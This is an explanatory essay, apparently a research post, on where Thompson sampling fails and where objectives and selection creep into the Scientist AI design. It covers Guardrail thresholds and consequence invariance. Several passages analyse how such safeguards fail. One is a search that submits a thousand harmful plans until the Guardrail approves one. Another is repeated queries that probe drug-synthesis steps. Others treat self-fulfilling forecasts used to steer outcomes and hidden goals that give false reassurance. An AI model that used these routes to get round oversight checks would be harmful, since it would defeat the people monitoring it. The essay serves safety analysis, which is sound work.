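*Thompson Sampling For Combinatorial Bandits* (Zhang and Combes, 2024) showed that a deliberately wrong model can work better than the correct one. The test had two options with 50 parts each, and each part succeeded 70% of the time in one option and 90% in the other. Programs that correctly modeled the results as yes-or-no had nearly linear regret over 20,000 rounds. Another program, which treated the results as continuous measurements with bell-shaped noise and drew from a widened posterior, had far lower regret.

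This program first tries every part and then relies on the observed averages, without adjusting them towards 50%. Zhang and Combes proved that its regret grows only polynomially with the number of parts. They call the result the "mismatched sampling paradox".

### Useful actions that are never the best

Thompson sampling also rarely takes an action already known to be inferior, because hardly any plausible hypothesis makes it the best one. According to Leike and colleagues, Lattimore and Szepesvári pointed out in 2017 that taking such an action can be the most efficient way to learn. Their example was a bandit in which the rewards of different actions depend on shared unknown weights. Optimistic methods such as UCB have the same weakness.

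Suppose a hospital has two drugs, one that cures 51% of patients and one that cures 50%, and each is equally likely to be the better one. A laboratory test would identify the better drug, but running it is as bad as losing one recovery. Thompson sampling never orders the test, because under either hypothesis it is better to prescribe the right drug immediately. It has to learn from patients' outcomes instead, and each outcome provides very little evidence. On average, it gives about 6,900 patients the wrong drug and loses about 69 recoveries.

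Thompson sampling and plurality both fail on the suitcase lock discussed earlier, even when no test is needed. The right combination earns 10 points, a wrong one earns 1, and passing earns 9. A guess among a million equally likely combinations earns 1.000009 points on average, so passing is much better. But neither method ever passes, because passing, like drug C in the three-drug hospital, is not the best action under any single hypothesis.

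Averaging over the hypotheses gives a more sensible answer. If the leading combination has probability p, trying it earns 10p + (1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 9 earned by passing only when p is above 8/9. Below that threshold, an agent maximizing expected reward in the current round should pass.

Thompson sampling loses so much on this lock because it starts with so little information. If worn digits narrow the possibilities to ten, it makes 4.5 wrong guesses on average and gives up 36 points, which it regains within 36 rounds of opening the lock.

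If the owner resets the lock at random before every round, and each hypothesis still names a combination for that round, Thompson sampling loses about 8 points per round forever, even though its probabilities are always exactly right.

### Which failures more accurate predictions would remove

"Better inference" can mean calculating the posterior more exactly from the same data or having more informative data about which action is best, and each addresses a different failure.

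| Failure | Does a more exact posterior fix it? | Do more informative data fix it? | Other remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation that keeps choosing a worse arm | Yes | Not if the error stays constant | Take the most probable arm once there is plenty of data |
| Approximation that leaves out the best arm | Yes | Yes | Occasional random choices |
| Wrong and confident prior | No | Yes | A less confident prior |
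| Routes with many sections | No | Yes | Wider random draws |
| Laboratory test that is never the best action | No | Yes | A rule that values information |
| Suitcase lock | No | Yes | Averaging before choosing |

Posterior sampling does not optimize well everywhere, and someone defending the weak-optimizer claim could cite any row of this table. But these failures would be a poor basis for a safety case, because Scientist AI is trained to give accurate probabilities, and the first two failures shrink as that training succeeds.

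The other four come mostly from having to learn by acting. Scientist AI's Predictor learns from a dataset collected by other people. If the dataset includes enough information to identify the better route or the lock's combination, a program that samples from the Predictor's answers can choose well from the first round. If it doesn't, a developer could use the remedies in the last column. Most are small changes to the rule that chooses actions and don't require retraining the Predictor.

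Nor do the failures make a system cautious. The driver's program gets stuck on the worse route in nearly half of its runs and finds the better one in the rest, and which of these happens has nothing to do with which route is safer. (The traps discussed earlier are worse, because there the exploration itself does the damage.)

Even with accurate probabilities, one real obstacle remains: finding good candidates. Fan and Pleiss (2026) write in *Adaptive Candidate Point Thompson Sampling for High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that programs usually compare a fixed set of candidate points, because finding the exact maximum of a sampled function is intractable. With two adjustable properties, 10,000 candidates allow 100 values of each. With 20 properties, they allow fewer than two values of each, so the best combination is almost certainly missing.

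Fan and Pleiss use the slope of the model's predictions to concentrate the candidates in promising directions, while Menet and colleagues train a language model to propose candidates. A Predictor that judged every plan correctly would need similar help, since it can only assess the plans that a person or another program gives it.

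## Where samples reach decisions in the Scientist AI design

The Scientist AI papers describe a Predictor and other parts that propose, check and select outputs. The people who use the answers also make their own decisions. The removal analysis of Thompson sampling suggests looking for three things at each of these points: an objective, a step that selects an action, and feedback from the results.

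| Point in the design | Objective | Selection step | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's answer | Match the posterior | None | None during a training run |
| Explainer | More accurate answers | Chooses which statements to consider, then averages | None from the outside world |
| Guardrail | Avoid listed harms | Blocks outputs above a threshold | None |
| Scaffold's choice among self-consistent predictions | Written criteria, such as lower predicted harm | Picks one prediction | None |
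| Experiment generator (2025) | Information about theories | Favours informative experiments | Results extend the data |
| Request for an action plan | The goal in the request | Samples or ranks plans | If results go into later queries |
| User who acts on answers | The user's own goal | The user's decision | If the user reports back or the next dataset records the results |

### The Predictor and the Explainer

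Training starts with rewriting the data, which Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes a record that a certain source made that claim on a certain date. Only measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven results enter as facts. The Predictor treats whether the Earth is flat as unobserved and infers the answer from all the records together. This is meant to make it explain what people write without imitating them, since imitation could bring in their goals.

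The dataset and the prior determine one correct probability for every well-posed query, and training pushes the Predictor towards it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05. The objective here is accuracy, and the Predictor has no action to select.

The Explainer proposes statements, and the system samples their truth values and averages over the results. Suppose a hospital asks whether a drug will damage patients' livers. The Explainer proposes the statement "the drug blocks a certain liver enzyme", and the Predictor gives it a probability of 20%. Damage has a probability of 70% if the statement is true and 5% if it is false, so the average is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 5% = 18%. A program that worked like Thompson sampling would draw one truth value and act as if the risk were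 70% or 5%.

An average over only a few draws keeps some of that randomness. With ten draws, there is an 11% chance that the statement is false in all of them, and the system then reports a 5% risk. A hospital that rejects any drug with a risk above 10% would wrongly accept this one. With 50 draws, the chance of wrongly accepting it falls to about 0.6%. Bengio and colleagues recommend conservative thresholds to allow for approximation errors.

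Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the Explainer, which proposes arguments, doesn't have to be neutral because a neutral estimator checks whatever it proposes. This check works well for bad arguments, but omissions are harder to catch. If the Explainer never mentions the enzyme, the hospital gets only the Predictor's quick first estimate, which may be wrong.

### Training with no stake in the outcome

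LawZero illustrates the danger in ordinary prediction with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to forecast how the team will do. The footballer can ensure an accurate forecast by predicting a loss and then playing badly. An AI system has the same option if its training rewards forecasts that come true after their release.

Consequence invariance removes that reward. The dataset is fixed before training, and no update may favour a Predictor because of the effects of its answers. The rule also covers indirect selection, so a developer may not release three versions, wait a month and keep the one whose forecasts turned out best.

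The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. To do so, it treats a released answer as an intervention, which is also how a sampler avoids learning from its own choices. For example, announcing that a bank has a 90% chance of failing may change what depositors do tomorrow, but it is not evidence about the bank's past accounts. During training, no signal passes from the predicted effects back to the answer that caused them.

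Bengio and colleagues also use symmetry to define consequence invariance formally. For example, suppose a marker moves one step left or right at a time along a line, and the forecast influences its movement. If the Predictor announces a 70% chance of a step to the right, the chance becomes 70%. Any forecast between 25% and 75% is self-fulfilling, so the Predictor can steer the marker and still be accurate. But left and right are mirror images here, and a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them that way. Any pull it exerts towards +5 on one side must match an equal pull towards −5 on the other, so it cannot drive the marker to +5 from everywhere. It could still drive the marker to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on the symmetries in the problem. The formal requirement also applies to the training process rather than to every Predictor along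 the way, since a network with random errors will rarely be symmetrical.

### What the safety theorem covers

The 2026 paper's theorem deals with the imperfect Predictors that real training produces. The designers first name a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the Guardrail would raise the log-odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answers.

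The proof groups Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far their answers are from the exact posterior overall. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when the networks start from random weights. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share. Then

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If one Predictor in a trillion were dangerous and training made such Predictors up to 1,000 times as common, the probability would be at most one in a billion. These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice.

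Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. They imagine a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 risky replies to each of 100 users. If each misjudgment had a probability of 1% and all were independent, the probability of the whole pattern would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem does not assume independence, but the tiny probability in this example depends on it. A single error, such as treating flattery as harmless, could cause all 10,000 misjudgments. If 1% of Predictors made that error, R would be at least 1%. In an appendix, they acknowledge that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors line up with changes that the training loss barely penalizes.

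C is plausibly small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal pointing towards the dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would be an accident. This is hard to verify. Researchers could refute a claimed value of R by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

Thompson sampling does not contradict the theorem, which concerns goals that arise inside the Predictor and show up as coordinated errors. A program that runs Thompson sampling does not rely on errors. It works best with an exact posterior, and its objective is in a separate, readable line of code.

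The wider safety argument depends on what people do with honest answers, because the definition of a dangerous Predictor includes the effects of its released answers on the world. If users could build a harmful agent out of accurate answers, the exact posterior might count as dangerous. Predictors very close to it would then be dangerous too, R would be close to 1, and the bound would give no protection. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the exact posterior is safe enough behind the Guardrail, and they place deliberate misuse outside the paper's scope.

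One objection to the Predictor itself is that a network might develop a goal of its own while learning to predict, becoming what AI safety researchers call an inner optimizer. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would have to either sustain the kind of coordinated errors they expect to be rare or reveal its planning in the Explainer's statements. They concede that this is only a partial answer, because some of a network's beliefs might never appear in words.

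In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different concern, that the exact posterior could include theories that explain the data well but contain hidden goals. The 2025 paper answers that a hidden agenda makes a theory longer and therefore less probable, and that planning uses computation the theory needs to predict accurately. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that a posterior containing a malicious agent would also predict the agent's harms, which would make the Guardrail more cautious. That reply is weaker against a theory that predicts accurately until a decisive moment and then gives false reassurance. The 2025 paper calls for more research on this threat.

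### The Guardrail's threshold and the Scaffold's choice

The Guardrail is the first point where the design deliberately responds to consequences. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. Before releasing that number, the Scaffold has the Predictor estimate the probability of harm if the number is released and if it isn't. The estimated risk with release is 30%, so the user gets a "no prediction" symbol instead.

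The 2026 paper states the rule in log-odds. If the risk without an answer is 1%, an answer that raises it to 30% multiplies the odds by about 42 and adds 3.7 to the log-odds. A threshold of 1 would block that answer but allow one that raises the risk from 30% to 50%, which adds only 0.85. Designers who care about absolute risk therefore need a much lower threshold when the risk is already high.

Small increases can also add up. If each of 50 answers adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the same event, together they can raise its probability from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that individually acceptable answers could combine this way, and suggest a risk budget for a whole deployment.

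A threshold removes options without ranking those that remain, so by itself it selects only weakly. It becomes part of a stronger selection process when another program searches for outputs that pass. Suppose 1,000 plans would reach a goal by doing harm, and the Guardrail has an independent 1% chance of missing each one. A user who proposes one of these plans has a 1% chance of getting it approved. A search that submits all 1,000 will get ten approved on average, and is almost certain to get at least one. If the harmful plans also score best on the goal, the search will choose one of those that were approved.

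The Scaffold also chooses which forecast to release when a forecast influences its own truth. Suppose that announcing a 5% chance of a bank failure keeps depositors calm, so the chance is 5%, while announcing 90% causes a run that raises the chance to 90%. Either announcement would be accurate once released. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues worried that even a pure predictor might in effect choose among such self-fulfilling prophecies. Their 2026 design gives the choice to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit, audited criteria and may prefer the announcement with less predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the prediction that commits to the least about the future.

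Choosing 5% over 90% is a decision about whether a bank survives, and it involves no sampling. The Scaffold can hardly be called neutral here, but the preference it applies is at least written down where an auditor can read it.

### A generator of experiments

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a system that runs no experiments and has no drive to settle an open question. By contrast, Bengio and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes training an experiment generator. The generator is more likely to suggest experiments that are expected to reveal more about which theory is true. To estimate how much an experiment would reveal, the system samples an experiment, draws a relevant theory from the posterior, and draws a result assuming that theory is correct. A second network learns from many such simulations to predict the information gain. People carry out or simulate the suggested experiments, and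 the results are added to the dataset.

With ten equally probable theories, an experiment that reliably separates five from the other five yields 1 bit of information. An experiment that tests only one theory yields 0.47 bits on average. If these were the only two options, a generator that samples experiments in proportion to information gain would produce the first about 68% of the time.

This cycle contains all three ingredients of optimization, with knowledge as the objective. Unlike Thompson sampling, it can order a laboratory test that is never the best treatment. It also has the risks of exploration, since a very informative experiment may be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues would have the Guardrail check proposed experiments. They also warn against a system that tampers with its sources of information, and suggest excluding the AI's own computations from the world it reasons about.

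The two descriptions are compatible if the generator counts as a separate component from the Predictor. The Predictor has no goal of learning more, but the research system around it favours actions that produce knowledge.

The proposed method for training the generator is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet. It builds an object step by step and learns to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a score called the reward. If the score is a theory's prior multiplied by its likelihood, the network samples from the posterior. If the score is information gain, it proposes experiments. If the score is how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, it searches for drugs. The training method is the same in each case, and the score determines the objective.

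The network selects more strongly when the score separates good objects from bad ones more sharply, so changing one number, the power to which the scores are raised, can turn a sampler into a near-maximizer. Suppose one molecule among a million scores 1 and the others score 0.5. Sampling in proportion to the score picks the best molecule about twice in a million draws. If every score is first raised to the 20th power, the best molecule becomes about a million times as likely as any other, and the network picks it 51% of the time. At the 30th power, the network picks it 99.9% of the time.

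Researchers have used GFlowNets in search loops for molecules and biological sequences, where measurements of one batch of candidates help train the network that proposes the next. *Thompson Sampling for Improved Exploration in GFlowNets* (Rector-Brooks and colleagues, 2023) adds Thompson sampling by giving the network several output layers, each representing a different guess about how to build good objects. For each new object, the program picks one layer at random and uses it for every step, much as posterior sampling keeps one hypothesis for a whole episode.

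One test used strings of 120 zeros and ones (2¹²⁰ possibilities), with higher scores for strings closer to a hidden set of targets. Training with Thompson sampling found 60% more targets than training on the network's own samples, with or without either of two simple kinds of added randomness. It took only about 15% more computation than earlier approaches. On a 64 × 64 grid, it also learned the intended distribution faster than every method it was compared with. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (2025) is a later paper on the same exploration problem.

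Rector-Brooks and colleagues left out the step of ordinary Thompson sampling that looks for the single best option. The chosen layer instead samples objects in proportion to their scores. Choosing between layers at random adds exploration, which makes the network better at covering a distribution, whether that distribution describes theories to average over or molecules to make.

### Plans, and the people who act on answers

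A request for a plan can introduce an objective without any reward function. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a plan, assuming that it succeeds:

P(plan | success) ∝ P(plan) × P(success | plan).

Suppose 90% of companies competing for contracts submit honest bids, which win 10% of the time, and the other 10% bribe an official, which works 90% of the time. A program that samples a typical company's plan will return bribery 10% of the time. If the user asks for the plan of a company that won a contract, this rises to 50%. If the user asks for a plan that won a company two contracts out of two, it rises to 90%, and for three out of three, to 99%. These probabilities are all accurate. The user introduced the objective by conditioning on winning, and conditioning on more wins selects more strongly for bribery.

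Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2025 that sampling high-probability plans can mimic reward maximization. They added that a goal that is hard to reach safely may lead the system to loopholes in the safety rules. Their defences include a Guardrail that rejects queries whose premise is contradictory or extremely improbable.

That defence also limits how much a query can raise a plan's probability, like a quantilizer's cap. Conditioning on an event with probability p can make a plan at most 1/p times as likely. If the Guardrail rejected every premise with a probability below 10%, no single query could make a plan more than ten times as likely. It would reject the premise of three wins out of three, which has a probability of about 7%. But Bengio and colleagues have a very small threshold in mind, and a threshold of one in a million would allow a millionfold increase.

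A user can also avoid the cap by asking about each plan separately. For example, a classifier trained only to estimate the probability that White wins after a given chess move has no goal by the 2025 paper's definition. A few lines of code can list White's 30 or so legal moves, get an estimate for each and play the move with the highest estimate. The resulting chess program is goal-directed by the same definition, although the classifier hasn't changed. The classifier's lack of a goal therefore doesn't limit how well the program plays.

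Bengio and colleagues accept this point in general terms in their 2026 paper. A Scaffold may query both an untrusted agent and a Guardrail, and they state that the resulting system "may thus be agentic even if the Predictor Q is not". In reply to critics who think that useful AI has to act, they say that the action can come from people or from auditable code. If a learned component chooses which databases to search or which tools to use, they want it judged by how much it improves prediction accuracy, not by its effects on the world. They also acknowledge that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

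This reply has value because an auditor can find the line that picks White's best move, whereas a goal hidden in a network's weights might go unnoticed. But being able to find that line doesn't make the chess program weaker, and it doesn't help if nobody audits the code.

For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest letting users ask factual questions but not questions about what an agent would do. This would block a request to describe how an expert chemist would make a drug. It would not obviously block a user from asking whether steps X, Y and Z produce the drug, then repeating the question with different steps until one set gets a high probability. The Guardrail would have to detect the danger in the individual queries or in their pattern.

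Even a user who writes no code adds a selection step by acting on the system's answers. Bengio and colleagues noted in 2025 that a question-answering system can count as an agent because it affects the world through its users. They considered this most worrying if the system had a goal such as long-term accuracy, which it could pursue by making the world more predictable. Consequence invariance is meant to prevent such a goal. Users still have their own goals, and better answers help them achieve those goals.

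### A laboratory that closes the loop

Suppose a laboratory is looking for a treatment for a resistant bacterium. There are ten equally probable theories about the bacterium's weak point, and each suggests a different treatment. The treatment suggested by the true theory clears 90% of infected cultures, and the others clear 20%. Each round goes as follows:

1. The laboratory asks for a plausible theory, and the system draws one with its posterior probability.
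2. A technician tries the treatment that is best under that theory on 20 cultures.
3. The laboratory records how many cultures cleared, and the result goes into the next training set.
4. The developer trains a new Predictor on the larger dataset, and the laboratory asks again.

This is Thompson sampling with one round per training run. In the first round, the average clearance rate is 27%. A wrong treatment clears about four cultures out of 20, which practically rules out its theory, while the right one clears about 18. On average, the laboratory tries 4.5 wrong treatments before it finds the right one, after which the clearance rate stays at 90%.

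This procedure breaks no rules of the 2026 design. Each Predictor learns from a dataset that stays fixed during its training, and none earns a reward when cultures clear. Bengio and colleagues explicitly allow observed deployment results to enter a later dataset as ordinary records. The Predictor can be perfectly honest throughout. The word "best" in step 2 introduces the objective, the technician carries out the selection, and step 3 supplies the feedback.

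The laboratory needs to record how it chose each treatment. If it recorded a random draw as an expert's judgement, the next Predictor could treat the choice itself as evidence for the theory, which is the error in the example with the prize and the frog.

The laboratory could also skip the retraining. The Predictor accepts context with every query, so the laboratory can include its results so far and ask for a theory that fits them. With exact inference, this gives the same posterior as training on the larger dataset. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries, but the laboratory keeps the results in its notebook and can supply them each time. Without retraining, a round takes only as long as the cultures need to grow. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that feeding results back in this way can lead to an agent.

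The laboratory may choose treatments by their results, but it would break consequence invariance if it trained two Predictors and kept the one whose theories led to more cleared cultures. Training would then favour Predictors for their effects on the world, including any that biased their answers to get a preferred treatment tried.

Suppose that one of the treatments clears 95% of cultures but also damages patients' kidneys. The laboratory measures only cultures, so the loop will tend to settle on that treatment, and every round will add evidence that it works. The same Predictor might estimate the kidney damage well from other data. But that estimate can stop the treatment only if somebody includes kidney damage among the harms that the Guardrail checks and the laboratory submits the treatment to the Guardrail before using it.
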